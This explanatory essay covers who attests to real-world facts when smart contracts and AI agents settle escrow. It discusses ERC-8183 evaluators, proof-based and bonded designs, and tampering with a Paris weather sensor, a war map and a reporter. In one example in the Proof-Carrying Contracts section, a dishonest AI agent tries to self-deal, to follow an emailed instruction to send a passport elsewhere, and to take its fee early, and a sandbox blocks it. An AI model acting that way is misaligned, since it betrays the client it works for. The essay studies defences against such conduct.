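# Who attests to real-world facts when AI agents enforce agreements automatically

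## Why an automatic agreement needs someone to report the facts

A smart contract is a computer program that holds money or other assets and pays them out under conditions written into its code. It runs on a blockchain, a shared ledger that many computers keep in identical copies, with none of them in charge. Nick Szabo, who proposed smart contracts, described one in 1994 as "a computerized transaction protocol that executes the terms of a contract". *Cryptocurrency Technologies Ethereum*, a set of University of New Mexico lecture slides, gives the vending machine as the classical example. On Ethereum, the best-known blockchain for such programs, a contract has a balance as a user's account does, but no user controls it, according to the Ethereum project's primer, *Introduction to smart contracts*. Once on the network, the contract runs as programmed.

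In escrow, a buyer who does not trust a seller leaves the money with a third party, often a lawyer or a bank, who releases it when the goods arrive and returns it if they do not. A smart contract can hold and release the money instead, so neither side can take it early and nobody has to rely on an escrow agent's honesty. But it cannot check whether the goods arrived, which was also the agent's job, because the goods are outside the blockchain.

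### Why the program cannot look for itself

Collins explains in *Oracles*, a page of Ethereum's developer documentation, that letting the program consult a website would break the network. Every computer on the network (a "node") runs the same program on the same inputs and must get the same result, because the ledger is authoritative only if the nodes agree. Nodes can therefore settle only questions that can be answered from the ledger itself, such as whether the owner of an account signed a payment or whether the account has enough money in it. If a program fetched the current price of ether, Ethereum's currency, from a website, two nodes running it a second apart could get different prices. A third node, replaying the transaction a year later to check the history, might find the site gone. If nodes compute different results from the same transaction, they no longer agree on who owns what.

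Someone outside can solve this by fetching the fact and writing it to the ledger as an ordinary transaction, so that every node reads the same stored value. Any person, program or network that reports outside facts to a smart contract is called an oracle. An oracle typically has a contract on the blockchain that takes requests and stores answers, and one or more machines elsewhere that fetch the answers.

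The nodes now agree again, but only on what the oracle reported. They can check that the report carries the right signature, but they can't check the weather, the election or the truck itself. *A Study of Blockchain Oracles* (2020) concludes that, since contracts accept whatever arrives as true, truth is "not transferred, but created by the oracle itself". The party whose statement an agreement treats as fact is its attester, and the money moves according to that statement even if it is false.

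A system built to need no trust still depends on someone to report the facts, and this dependence is called the oracle problem. Collins breaks it into correctness, availability and the incentive to report honestly. Correctness here means only that the data came from the right place and that nobody altered it on the way. Allen, Anchuri and colleagues (2026) write in *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* that an oracle can verify that a weather report came from a particular website, but not that the report is accurate. Researchers have often overlooked the oracle problem. *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (2026) cites a count of 142 journal papers on blockchain applications, of which only 15% considered the role of oracles.

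### Why AI agents would want such agreements

An AI agent is an AI system that plans and carries out tasks, including purchases, usually on behalf of a person or a company. Two agents that want to trade can't rely on promises alone, because either can make a promise and then break it. Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues (2020), in *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*, point out that cooperation can fail for this reason alone, even between parties who understand each other perfectly. They illustrate this with the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each of two players does better by defecting, whatever the other does, though both would be better off if both cooperated. An unconditional promise to cooperate doesn't help, since the other player can take the benefit and defect. A binding commitment to cooperate if and only if the other does is enough, because the other player then does best by cooperating too.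 Dafoe and colleagues list smart contracts among the tools for making such commitments, including ones "conditional on states of the world", without a central authority to enforce them.

People mostly rely on the law to make commitments binding. Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025) note in *Infrastructure for AI Agents* that AI agents are not legal entities, and Xu (2026) argues for blockchains on that basis in *The Agent Economy*. An agent cannot sue another agent, so the smart contract has to serve as the agreement, the escrow agent and the court. Allen and colleagues add that agents respond less than humans do to legal or reputational threats, so a protocol that makes bad behaviour directly expensive may suit them better.

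An agent's owner can usually be sued, and Chan and colleagues propose ways of tying an agent's actions to a person or company who can be held responsible for them. Where such a tie exists and both owners are subject to the same courts, automatic enforcement is only a convenience. It matters most when the owners are unknown or live in different countries, or when the sum is too small to be worth a lawsuit.

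Even so, Chan and colleagues expect software commitments to be more fruitful for agents in the short term than commitments that rest on legal threats or social norms. One agent can write the contract, the other can read the code before accepting, and the core technology does not need to be adapted for machines. The main limitation they see is that an agreement may depend on physical facts, such as the condition of a building, and "without a reliable digital connection to such sources, smart contracts are inapplicable." In Xu's example of two agents doing business, the job is a computation that comes with a cryptographic proof of completion. The contract can check that proof itself, which avoids the difficulty, but few things that people buy come with such a proof.

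So a smart contract doesn't quite provide the commitment that solves the Prisoner's Dilemma. It pays on a report that the other side cooperated, and if the other side can influence that report, the dilemma remains. Duley, Gambacorta and colleagues (2023) make the same point about trade finance in *The oracle problem and the future of DeFi*, a Bank for International Settlements bulletin. Payments that depend on events could ease a lender's worry about what a borrower will do, but if someone can manipulate the data behind them, the lender is no better off than before.

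### From the truck to the money

Suppose a buyer's agent locks 10,000 dollars in escrow for a carrier's agent. The contract pays the carrier if a load of chilled goods arrives by Friday without ever exceeding 8 degrees Celsius on the way. Otherwise the buyer gets the money back. The process runs from the event through a source, a report, aggregation, a chance to challenge and finality to the payment. Nechepurenko (2026), who used public ledger data to reconstruct how this process works on the betting platform Polymarket, argues in *Resolution Is Not Settlement, Part I* that these are distinct states with different consequences for the money, rather than a single moment of resolution. The stages also fail in different ways.

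An agreement can go wrong at the event itself if its terms are vague. The air in a container and the middle of a pallet can differ by several degrees, so a contract that requires goods to stay cold but doesn't specify which temperature counts leaves the attester to decide. Someone can also interfere with the physical conditions. *Manipulation-Resistant Oracles via Continuous Peer Prediction* (2026) gives the example of landowners who earn money for carbon stored in their soil. Moisture affects the measurement, so a change in how wet the site is can look like a change in carbon. The sensors work correctly, and the oracle relays "a true reading of an engineered reality".

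The **source** is where a fact is first recorded, here a temperature logger in the container and an arrival scan at the warehouse. A logger can drift or lose power. It may also belong to the carrier, who wants low temperature readings, while the scanner belongs to the buyer, who might prefer a late arrival time.

An oracle reads the logger and writes the result onto the ledger. Duley and colleagues describe a similar contract, in which a payment between two developers depends on the temperature in a city on a given date, and one of them bribes the oracle to report less than 10 degrees on a warmer day. *Two thousand years of the oracle problem* (2025) lists what a sound report needs: a known source, ways to verify that the data came from that source and that nobody changed it afterwards, and availability when the contract needs it. Availability matters in this escrow because the money goes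 back to the buyer if no report comes by the deadline, so a well-timed outage can benefit the buyer as much as a false report.

To avoid relying on one reporter, many oracles combine several reports into one value, for example by taking the median. In the common design that Allen and colleagues describe, a committee of nodes fetches the data independently and a filter removes outliers. This works as long as the dishonest share of nodes stays below some limit, such as a third. But nodes may copy each other's answers or send a standard answer without checking the data. Even if every node does check, combining their reports can't correct an error in a logger they all read.

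Many designs wait before making an answer final so that anyone who disagrees can dispute it. This fails if nobody who knows the truth is watching, or if a dispute would cost more than the objector could recover. The people who decide the dispute can also rule wrongly, by mistake or on purpose.

Nechepurenko defines an answer as final when the ordinary challenge route can no longer change it and the contract can use it. He adds that this is not a claim about the truth or the law. A false answer becomes final as easily as a true one. Duley and colleagues imagine their temperature contract paying out every day for a year based on one recorded reading. Even if someone exposes the fraud on the first day, the payments continue. They also find that legal recourse is largely unclear when false information triggers a contract, which is a problem for agents that turned to automatic agreements because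 they had no court to go to.

The payment can go wrong if the code contains a mistake, and the money can stay stuck if the answer arrives in a form the contract cannot use. More often, the problem starts at an earlier step, and the program works exactly as written but pays the wrong party.

How hard an adversary will try to corrupt any of these links depends on the cost of corruption and the gain from corruption. The cost is what the adversary must lose to make the oracle give a false answer, and the gain is what that answer is worth to the adversary, inside the agreement and outside it. For the carrier, the gain may be more than 10,000 dollars, since a clean temperature record could also defeat a claim for spoiled goods. For oracles that decide by a vote of people with money at stake, *The Oracle Is Not Enough* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives the basic requirement that the amount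 needed to control the vote should be at least as large as the potential gain.

### Where the evidence comes from

Escrow between AI agents is too new to have much of a record. Most of what we know about attacks on oracles comes from crypto lending and prediction markets, where programs have paid out large sums based on reported facts, giving people a strong incentive to tamper with the reports.

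A crypto lending protocol is a set of smart contracts that lends one digital asset against a deposit of another. The contracts need a price to check whether the deposit still covers the loan, and an oracle supplies it as a regularly updated feed. Smith + Crown's *Oracle Problem* notes that if the deposit falls too far in value, the contracts may liquidate the position automatically, selling the deposit to repay the loan. A false price can therefore cause an honest borrower to lose the deposit. In 2020, a brief distortion in the price of Dai, a digital dollar, led to about 89 million dollars of liquidations on the lending platform Compound, according to Duley and colleagues, who also cite losses of 403.2 million dollars in 41 oracle manipulation attacks across the industry in 2022. The sums at stake remain large. Aave, the biggest such protocol, had 16.36 billion dollars locked in and 11.89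 billion out in loans on 10 November 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Aave’s Lending Markets Hold $16.36 Billion in TVL* (2026).

A prediction market lets people trade claims on a future event. A "Yes" claim pays a fixed amount if the event happens and nothing if it does not, and a "No" claim does the reverse, so whoever declares the outcome decides who gets the money. Trading on the 2026 US elections came to 2.7 billion dollars, compared with 8.5 billion for the 2024 elections, according to Radde (2026), *How the 2026 Midterms Played Out on Kalshi and Polymarket*. Kalshi alone handled about 142 billion dollars of trading on all subjects in the third quarter of 2026, according to Gouker (2026), *What We Learned About Prediction Markets From Robinhood’s Q3 Earnings*. But Kalshi is a company that settles its own markets, so its volume is little evidence about oracles that have no one in charge.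 Polymarket is a better test because it uses an outside oracle, UMA, that accepts answers from the public and sends disputed ones to a vote. In Nechepurenko's data, Polymarket's questions drew 159,447 proposed answers and 1,604 disputes, a low rate of about one dispute per hundred answers, though answers that nobody disputed may still be wrong.

Of this evidence, the lending record applies least to the chilled goods. A widely traded asset has a price on many markets at once, so an oracle can compare them, and it can check the price again a minute later. The truck makes its journey once, with perhaps one logger on board. Still, the lending losses plainly show that a contract will act on a false number as promptly as on a true one, and this also holds for the chilled goods.

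Prediction markets are closer, since they also settle one-off events under written rules that need interpreting. But thousands of strangers can check an election result, and those on the other side of the bet have reason to. Perhaps four or five people know how warm a particular container got, and most of them work for one of the parties. On the other hand, anyone can buy into a prediction market and then stand to profit from a false outcome, whereas in a simple escrow the direct gain goes to one of two known parties. The soil carbon case may be the closest, because it involves a physical measurement that the buyer cannot independently check, but it has no comparable record of financial losses.

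No one would spend a million dollars corrupting an oracle over a single shipment worth ten thousand dollars. But a thousand such shipments that depend on the same oracle are worth ten million dollars, which could make corrupting it profitable.

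## Who decides in agreements between AI agents

In the main escrow design that developers have proposed for AI agents, the attester is a single account. *ERC-8183* (Crapis, Lim and colleagues, 2026), a draft Ethereum standard published in February 2026, calls this account the evaluator. The draft describes a smart contract that holds the payment while one agent works for another. An ERC (Ethereum Request for Comments) of this kind fixes the functions a contract offers, so that software written by strangers can use it. The contract only carries out a judgment that the evaluator makes elsewhere, although CryptoSlate described the draft as an attempt to make judgment programmable.

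### One job, from open to paid

The client pays for the job, the provider does it, and the evaluator decides whether the provider gets the money. Each is an address on the blockchain, and the contract cannot detect whether a person, an AI agent or another contract controls it. In the chilled-goods example, the buyer's agent is the client and the carrier's agent is the provider. Suppose they choose a freight inspector's agent as evaluator.

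The job starts as *open*. The buyer's agent creates it with an evaluator, an expiry time and a description, which in this case gives the Friday deadline and the 8-degree limit. The agent can name the carrier immediately or later, for instance after taking bids. No money has moved yet, and the buyer's agent can still cancel. The contract stores the description only as plain text, so its code doesn't check whether the carrier meets the Friday deadline or the 8-degree limit.

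When the buyer's agent pays in the 10,000 dollars, the job becomes *funded*. The buyer cannot withdraw after that, a rule Crapis and colleagues chose to protect providers who have started work. But the evaluator can reject the job and refund the buyer even while the truck is still on the road.

After unloading, the carrier's agent moves the job to *submitted* by sending a short reference to its evidence, such as a hash of the temperature log and the arrival scan. A hash is a fingerprint computed from a file. The evaluator can use it to check that the log it received is the one the carrier submitted, but not whether that log is genuine.

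Now only the evaluator can accept or reject. If it accepts, the job is *completed* and the carrier gets the money, less any fees. If it rejects, the job is *rejected* and the buyer gets everything back. If the load warmed to 8.3 degrees for ten minutes, the evaluator must still choose between the full price and nothing. Once the expiry time passes without a verdict, anyone can trigger a refund and the job is *expired*, even if the carrier delivered on time and the evaluator went offline. The parties therefore need to set the expiry later than Friday midnight to give the evaluator time to look at the evidence, but every extra day keeps the buyer's money locked up if the truck never comes.

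A broken add-on favours the client, just as silence does. The client may attach a "hook", a separate contract that runs its own checks before and after most steps. A faulty or malicious hook can block submission and acceptance until the job expires, but not the refund, which Crapis and colleagues deliberately exempted from hooks.

The reference code that accompanies the draft can give the evaluator a financial incentive to accept work. The evaluator can earn a share of the price for accepting work but earns nothing for rejecting it, so an inspector who reports a warm pallet gives up the fee. The same code lets an administrator replace the contract's program, so anyone who uses the code unchanged relies on that administrator as well as the evaluator.

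Crapis and colleagues warn that the design gives one account so much power that "a malicious evaluator can complete or reject arbitrarily". The standard includes no dispute process. They advise using reputation or staking for valuable jobs, but the standard requires neither.

The evaluator may also be a smart contract that verifies a cryptographic proof, which suits a computation like the one in Xu's example. For the chilled goods, such a contract would still need an oracle to supply the temperature.

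The standard was still a draft in late November 2026, and there is little evidence of its use, most of it from developers on the Ethereum Magicians forum. In April 2026 Bakugo32, a developer at the Demsys project, reported in the *ERC-8183* discussion thread that the project's version was running on a test network with two evaluators, both its own. Outside evaluators soon joined, and one of them, ThoughtProof, reported there that it had approved job number one. The version Demsys deployed in May still used imitation dollars and was awaiting an audit, according to a later part of the thread. Demsys also welcomed another developer's system as the first production deployment of *ERC-8183* it knew of. These announcements and single test jobs give no error rate for evaluators.

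### What payment and reputation records prove

An agent's signed payment records do not prove that it got what it paid for. In x402, a protocol for payments made as part of ordinary web requests, the agent signs an intent to pay and a "facilitator" carries out the transfer on the blockchain, according to Crapis and colleagues. The records can show that whoever held the agent's key authorised the payment and that the money moved. Google's Agent Payments Protocol, AP2, focuses on authorisation. TodayOnChain notes that the protocol can prove that someone approved a purchase but not that the outcome occurred.

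For the chilled goods, such records could show that the buyer let its agent spend 10,000 dollars on freight and that the carrier received it. They would look the same if the load had arrived at 15 degrees. ThoughtProof complained early in the *ERC-8183* thread that "everyone verifies the payment, nobody verifies the work." It builds software for evaluators, so it has an interest in the matter.

ERC-8004 is a companion standard that gives agents a public identity and a place to collect feedback. Crapis and colleagues recommend it because ERC-8183 doesn't keep reputations. They suggest counting a completed job in the provider's favour and a rejected one as negative or neutral, depending on who rejected it and why. An expired job might count slightly against whichever side failed to act. ERC-8004 also has a validation registry, where an evaluator can post a proof for a contract to read before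 it decides. A buyer's agent could use these records to turn away carriers with poor histories or to choose an evaluator with a long history.

The records are built from evaluators' verdicts, so if an evaluator accepts a spoiled load, the carrier's history gains a successful delivery. A forum participant called agenttech, who works on a related draft standard, described the worst case in the *ERC-8183* thread. One actor controls both the provider and the evaluator through two addresses, the job completes normally, and the client gets nothing. The ledger contains no evidence of harm, so the reputation system has nothing to record. It could even reward the fraud, because under the scoring rule that Demsys wrote for its version, a completed job improves the standing of both the provider and the evaluator.

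### The argument over who should be evaluator

A client can release the money itself by naming itself evaluator, which answers the first question in the thread. This is quick and private, and may be good enough for a small job with a well-known client. But as agenttech pointed out, the client can then reject work that an honest provider has delivered, and the provider has no recourse. The provider can see who the evaluator is before starting work, so its real protection is to refuse the job.

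Some critics thought the draft was solving the wrong problem. One, wjmelements, said that card companies already hold money in escrow and that nothing in the design was specific to agents. He would make payment the default, since challenges should be rare in a healthy economy, and put evidence on the ledger only in a dispute. That would reverse what happens when no one responds. The carrier would be paid if its evaluator went offline, and also if the buyer failed to notice the spoiled load in time.

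Demsys wanted to take the choice of evaluator away from the client. In its version, candidates lock up tokens in a registry and wait at least a day before they are eligible. The contract then picks one pseudo-randomly for each job, with better odds for larger stakes. Evaluators who make provably wrong decisions lose part of their stake. Bakugo32 argued that this prevents a client from judging its own job and leaves a dishonest provider relying on luck. The point about providers seems right, but the claim about clients is too strong, because a client can stake under another address as easily as a provider can. Either party's chance of judging its own job equals its share of the eligible stake, which is small in a large pool but not in a pool of two.

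Bakugo32 accepted that a contract can check whether two addresses differ but not whether different people control them. Participants proposed that outside services score how independent two addresses appear, and that contracts check the score before assigning roles. Such a service would also be an oracle, but it would report on the evaluator rather than the goods.

Penalties have a similar problem, because somebody has to establish how warm the container really was before a registry can punish the freight inspector for a wrong verdict. Agenttech suggested an arbitrator above the evaluator, to whom a client could appeal. The draft standard ERC-8210, which agenttech works on, takes a related approach in which the provider locks up collateral for each job, the client can file a claim against it, and a "claims resolver" decides. This gives the client a second hearing from someone other than the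 evaluator, but it also adds another party whose decisions determine who gets paid.

Others would give the role to a group. ThoughtProof has several AI models from different companies judge the work and checks whether they agree. *ERC-8033* (Parikh and Ross, 2025) proposes a standard for councils of AI agents that submit answers to a question. One developer already sends high-stakes decisions to a person, who signs an approval or a refusal before the deadline. All of these work without changes to ERC-8183, because the contract identifies the evaluator only by an address.

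A wrong verdict can also harm later jobs. Suppose an evaluator approves one agent's poor output, which then feeds into the work of a second, third and fourth agent before the failure appears. A participant in the thread noted that the client would probably claim against the last agent's collateral, though that agent may have done nothing wrong. By then it is hard to trace the failure back to the evaluator who approved the original work.

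In May a developer of trading agents asked whether one agent could act as client, provider and evaluator at once. Bakugo32 said no, since an agent that judges its own work is only vouching for itself. The principle is sound, but the draft standard does not require it and explicitly lets the client be the evaluator.

### Replacing the evaluator with a proof

In *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (October 2026), Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi try to leave as little as possible to anyone's judgment. The parties write their agreement in a formal language. The agent doing the work runs inside a sealed environment, the Airlock, which holds the escrow and is the agent's only way of acting on the world. To take any action, such as booking a hotel, the agent must submit a mathematical proof that the action complies with the contract. A small program checks the proof, and the Airlock performs the action only if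 the proof is valid. Checking a proof is easy even when finding it is hard, so the hard part is left to the agent, which nobody needs to trust.

Each tool the agent can use comes with a model of every state that using the tool might lead to. A state is a record of things such as money committed, hotels booked and messages sent. C(s) means that state s satisfies the contract's clauses, and D(i, s, s′) means that using the tool with input i in state s may lead to state s′. The agent must prove, for every compliant state s that fits what it can see, that D(i, s, s′) implies C(s′). It must also prove that the model allows at least one outcome, since otherwise an action the model does not cover would pass trivially. The Airlock writes the statement to be proved, so the agent can't substitute an easier one.

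The main example is a family whose agent hires a travel agency's agent to arrange a three-night trip and a visa. Spending must stay within 2,000 euros including fees, the passport may go only to the consulate, and every hotel needs a rating of at least 7 out of 10. An "expert", in this case an AI model with a fixed prompt, rates the hotels from photos and reviews. The agency earns 300 euros, held in escrow, once it has booked all three nights and obtained the visa. If the consulate refuses the visa or 30 days pass first, the family gets that money back.

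The agency's agent in the example is dishonest. It tries to book a hotel that pays the agency commission, but fails because the hotel has no rating. It requests a rating and gets a 5, and a second request returns the same recorded 5. Later it receives an email with instructions to send the passport to a strange address, and the Airlock blocks this because there is no proof that it is allowed. The agent also tries to collect the fee before the visa arrives, and fails again. Once the conditions are met, the agent proves it and the money goes out without the family's approval.

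What the proofs cover in each case is the record. The rest depends on somebody's conduct or judgement.

| Term of the travel contract | What the agent proves | What the family takes on trust |
|---|---|---|
| Spend at most 2,000 euros | The recorded spending limits add up to no more than 2,000 euros | The payment provider never charges above a limit |
| Hotels rated 7 or more | The recorded rating is at least 7 | The expert judged well, from honest photos and reviews |
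| Passport only to the consulate | The recipient is on the approved list | The listed address is really the consulate's |
| Rooms for three nights | A recorded confirmation exists for each night | The hotels are holding the rooms |
| Visa granted | The record shows a granted visa | The message behind the record is genuine and correct |

Ciliberto and colleagues call the step from records to reality the step from compliance to safety, and they say it requires fidelity and adequacy. Fidelity means that the records remain a valid description of the world for as long as the contract runs. Adequacy means that the parties have the protection they wanted in any world that compliant records validly describe. If both hold, along with conditions on the software and the tool models, the protection holds in the world at every moment of the contract, whatever the agent tries. They proved this theorem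 and checked their proofs in the proof assistant Lean.

To enforce the budget, the Airlock records a spending limit for each payment before it sends the instruction. If the provider charges no more than each limit, total charges are at most the sum of the recorded limits, which the agent has proved to be at most 2,000 euros. The Airlock's makers can prove that it records the limit first, because this is a property of its program, but they rely on the provider, a separate company, to keep its promise to respect the limit. If the provider allows a small overrun, the theorem is still mathematically valid, but the family may pay more than 2,000 euros unless the recorded limit includes the overrun.

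The hotel rooms are harder to verify, because a signature on a confirmation shows which service sent it, but the hotel may have cancelled since. The contract can treat a confirmation as valid only until a stated expiry, but someone must still make sure that hotels honour it. Adequacy can also fail if the parties leave something out. In another of the paper's examples, a contract requires a flight and a hotel but not matching dates, so the agent can meet every clause and deliver a useless trip.

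The agreement still depends on a verdict from an expert, which Ciliberto and colleagues define as a procedure "whose verdict counts as the truth". They acknowledge that a hotel could write its description to win a good rating. Recording the expert's answer keeps the agent from asking repeatedly until it gets the answer it wants, but it also preserves a mistaken answer unless the contract specifies when new evidence reopens the question. Ciliberto and colleagues recommend testing an expert on borderline and adversarial cases before signing.

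This also requires that the agent cannot bypass the Airlock. If it could use the payment account directly, the ledger would no longer record all the spending. The parties check the Airlock's software through hardware attestation, so they must also trust the hardware. Ciliberto and colleagues want the parties to agree before signing on who is responsible for each unproved assumption, what evidence supports it, and what happens if it fails. They leave to future work the design of deposits or insurance and any test of whether agents can find the proofs in time.

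The scheme leaves less opportunity for abuse than an ERC-8183 evaluator does. In the chilled-goods deal, the buyer could not refuse to pay once the records met the conditions, and nobody could approve a load whose log showed 9 degrees. But if the carrier owns the logger, the carrier becomes the attester. Its agent can prove that the highest recorded temperature was 7.6 degrees, but not that the logger was in the container.

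### Paying for the harm afterwards

*Bonded Recourse for Smart-Contract Settlement of Compensable Agent Side Effects* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, September 2026) describes Recourse, a protocol for cases where prevention fails. It compensates for damage left by an action that an agent had permission to take. Before the action, the agent's operator locks up collateral and registers a contract that fixes what the agent may touch, how to repair damage, what counts as evidence and how to calculate the payout. In the paper's main example, an agent deletes too much from a database. Software first restores what it can from a backup, and a formula then calculates a payout of at most 1,000 dollars based on the rows still missing and the time offline.

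Who decides whether harm occurred depends on who signed the evidence. The system uses receipts, one describing what the action did and another describing what the repair achieved. If the company hosting the database signed them, or if anyone can recompute the result from public data, the claim can take an "optimistic" route, in which it succeeds unless someone posts a bond and disputes it within a set period. If only the operator's software signed the receipts, arbitrators decide, because the operator has a reason to understate the damage. If the only evidence is the claimant's account, the default set in the contract applies.

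In a simulation, Recourse reduced uncompensated harm by about half compared with permission checks and local repair alone. In one setting, it fell from 5,000 units to 2,470. Payouts accounted for less than half of that reduction (1,198 units). The other 1,332 units of harm never happened, because fewer of the damaging actions ran under Recourse. An ordinary escrow company applying the same payout rule did exactly as well in the simulation. According to Bindschaedler and colleagues, the blockchain also prevents an operator from refusing to pay after losing and lets outsiders dispute a claim.

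This depends on those outsiders challenging false claims. When claimants inflated their losses and nobody challenged them, residual loss rose to about five times the normal level. If a challenger must post the same bond as the claimant, a dispute is worth the risk only when the challenger is more than 50% sure that the claim is false, and the threshold is higher if the evidence is expensive to check. Small or obscure claims may not have a challenger who is that sure.

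The prototype has not yet shown that the optimistic route can get the evidence it requires. Bindschaedler and colleagues tested it on a database, a code repository and a simulated cloud service, all on machines they controlled, and only their own software signed the receipts. Under their rules, claims based on those receipts would go to arbitration. The current software does not support the channel needed to get signatures from real hosting companies.

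Recourse would not cover a spoiled load because it excludes physical damage, data leaks and irreversible transfers. If the carrier's agent wiped part of a shipping database, Recourse could compensate the buyer up to the agreed cap.

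## Tampering at the source, and proof of where data came from

An oracle can relay its source accurately and still send money to the wrong party if the source is wrong. The best-documented cases come from Polymarket, where markets worth hundreds of thousands of dollars or more can depend on a single thermometer or map.

### The thermometer at Charles de Gaulle

Polymarket takes bets on the highest temperature in Paris each day. Until mid-April 2026 it settled them using automated readings from one weather station, which the national forecasting service, Météo-France, runs at Charles de Gaulle airport. On the evenings of 6 and 15 April the readings jumped by 4 and 5 degrees Celsius, and both jumps set the day's high, according to Insurance Journal's *France Probes Weather Data Tampering After Surge in Polymarket Bets* (2026).

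Kennedy, Courbebaisse and Baudier Kim report in *France investigates suspected tampering with weather sensors after Polymarket bets* that the temperature on the afternoon of 6 April averaged 18 degrees until about 7 p.m., when the sensor's reading suddenly rose to 22 and then dropped back. On 15 April, the reading reached 18.8 degrees in the late afternoon and had fallen to 16.9 when it climbed to 21.9 in 12 minutes, while the humidity fell abruptly.

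Three accounts won several times what they staked. One, less than a month old, won nearly 14,000 dollars on 6 April with a stake of 735 dollars, and another 2,200 by betting that the high would not be 18 degrees, according to DL News' *Polymarket bettors bag big win betting on the weather*. On 15 April a second account made 21,398 dollars from a bet of 119. NPR's *French police probe suspected weather device tampering after odd Polymarket bet* (2026) adds that this stake was about 20 times the account's usual one and that the holder later deleted the account. A third turned 500 dollars into more than 3,000. Reports differ on which temperatures the two biggest winners backed. The two markets together drew about 1.4 million dollars, and each had more than double the usual volume for a Paris temperature market that month.

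The evidence that someone interfered with the station is fairly strong. Ruben Hallali, a meteorologist who once worked at Météo-France, told DL News that the jumps appeared at no neighbouring station, and the analytics firm Bubblemaps found the same for 15 April. After its technicians examined the data and inspected the site, Météo-France filed a complaint with the airport police for tampering with an automated data processing system, citing its analysis of the readings and "physical findings regarding one of our instruments".

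Météo-France has not said what those findings were. The popular explanations, a hair dryer or a lighter, come from forum users, some of them joking, and nobody has confirmed either. Nobody has publicly shown that the winning bettors touched the station or knew who did. The timing and size of the bets make a connection likely, but the bettors could also have been lucky or copied someone else's bet.

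The cybercrime unit of the Paris prosecutor's office opened an investigation on 4 May and gave it to OFAC, the French office for combating cybercrime. The French gambling regulator, ANJ, reported this in *Promotion of illegal gambling services* (2026), a notice dated 17 July. ANJ still wrote only that sensors "may have been hacked", and it mentioned no arrest or charge. It also complained that Polymarket did not check the identity of its French and European users, and announced an order to French internet providers to block the site on the ground that it promotes illegal gambling. Polymarket challenged the block in court in August, according to 24matins' *Polymarket attaque son blocage en France et relance le bras de fer* (2026).

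On 19 April, Polymarket had moved its Paris bets to the weather station at Le Bourget, another airport near the city. The bets no longer relied on the suspect thermometer, but they still depended on a single instrument. Comparing several sensors would have exposed a jump at only one of them.

People noticed the jumps quickly. Members of Infoclimat, an association of weather enthusiasts, reported the first one to Météo-France, but the second followed nine days later and bettors collected on both. Hallali was watching because his company certifies readings from the airport for parametric insurance, which pays when a measurement meets a set condition, without proof of loss. Such a policy resembles the escrow for chilled goods. Payments unrelated to Polymarket therefore also depended on the thermometer, so the gain from corrupting it could have been larger than the betting profits. Pilots and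 air traffic controllers use the station's data too, and Hallali warned that an error there can be dangerous.

Reporters traced about 40,000 dollars in winnings. If somebody did heat the sensor for that money, a fairly small prize was enough to motivate tampering with a national weather service's equipment at France's largest airport.

### An edit to a war map

The Institute for the Study of War (ISW), a think tank in Washington, publishes an interactive map of the front lines in Ukraine. Polymarket has used it to decide bets on whether Russia would capture particular towns. One such market, in November 2025, was on Myrnohrad in eastern Ukraine, and bettors put $1.3 million into it, according to Responsible Statecraft's *Think tanker altered Ukraine war map before big Polymarket payout*. Most observers thought Russia was extremely unlikely to capture the town by the deadline, so a winning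 "Yes" bet could return as much as 33,000%.

Shortly before the market closed, the map showed Russian forces in control of a key intersection in Myrnohrad. The market paid the "Yes" side, and by the next morning the map no longer showed the advance. Russia had not taken the town, and the fighting there continued.

The Institute for the Study of War's *Statement on ISW Mapping Methodology* (17 November 2025) confirms that someone made an "unauthorized and unapproved edit" and that staff removed it before the next day's work began. The institute apologised to its readers but did not mention betting, identify who made the edit or give a motive. The day after the statement, it removed one researcher's name from its website and maps. An unnamed source told Responsible Statecraft that the institute had fired this person, but the institute has not confirmed this.

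The published times also conflict. 404 Media's *'Unauthorized' Edit to Ukraine's Frontline Maps Point to Polymarket's War Betting* reports that the false advance was on the map just before 10:48 UTC on 15 November, early morning in Washington. The institute says the edit was made the following night. Some bettors have since pointed to a map from late October that showed a Russian advance in Kupiansk just before another market closed, when two rival maps showed none. That map is weak evidence of tampering, because front lines are often uncertain and people who lose a bet are quick to suspect fraud.

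In the Myrnohrad case, the oracle used the right page from the right publisher. A stricter check on where the data came from would not have changed the outcome, because the false advance was on the institute's own map.

The institute responded by labeling the map's status. While staff are making changes, a note warns readers not to treat the map as the institute's assessment for the day, and a second note replaces it once the changes are final. This gives a source something like the finality that oracles have. A market could wait for the second note before using the map, so an edit that lasts only a few hours overnight would not count. The notes would not stop an insider with the authority to mark a false map as final.

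The institute also told 404 Media that it "strenuously objects" to the use of its maps for betting and does not consent to it. Neither it nor Météo-France volunteered to be an attester; strangers wrote their names into contracts. They earn nothing from the bets, and they protect their data well enough for readers and pilots, which may not be enough given the money at stake. They may not know how much money depends on a given reading.

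### Pressure on a reporter

On 10 March 2026 Emanuel Fabian, the military correspondent of *The Times of Israel*, reported that an Iranian missile had hit open ground near the city of Beit Shemesh without injuring anyone. Polymarket was taking bets on whether Iran would strike Israel that day, and its rules did not count intercepted missiles. People who had bet "No" therefore needed the explosion to have come from fragments of an intercepted missile. *Gamblers trying to win a bet on Polymarket are vowing to kill* (Fabian, 2026) describes what these bettors did to get his report changed.

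They began with polite emails asking for a correction. Fabian replied that, as far as he knew from the military, a warhead had landed, and that fragments do not normally cause an explosion of that size. Someone then circulated a screenshot of a fake email in which he appeared to agree that the missile had been intercepted. A journalist at another outlet passed on a request from an acquaintance, who later admitted to betting on the market and offered that journalist a share of the winnings for persuading Fabian. Finally, a man calling himself Haim sent Fabian death threats that included details about his family and where he lived. Haim claimed that the report would cost his side 900,000 dollars and offered Fabian money to change it.

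Fabian considered giving in to the threats. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *A journalist reported a missile strike. Then came the death threats* (2026) quotes him as asking himself, "Do I just change it? Because it doesn't really matter". He would not usually have followed up on exactly where the debris came from after a harmless blast. But he left the report as it was and went to the police. Polymarket condemned the threats and announced that it had banned the accounts involved and would pass their details to the authorities.

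Most of the money was bet after the missile had landed. The *Inquirer* reports that about $200,000 was at stake at the end of 10 March, and that bettors added another $7 million while the outcome was in dispute. Fabian puts the total at more than $14 million. On either figure, far more money came to depend on his paragraph after he wrote it. A source that nobody had a reason to corrupt on the day of the event can become worth corrupting a week later if the answer is still not final.

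In this affair, cryptography could have dealt with only the fake screenshot, because the supposed email never came from Fabian. If he had given in and rewritten the article, readers would have found false information on a genuine page of *The Times of Israel*.

### What a signature on a reading proves

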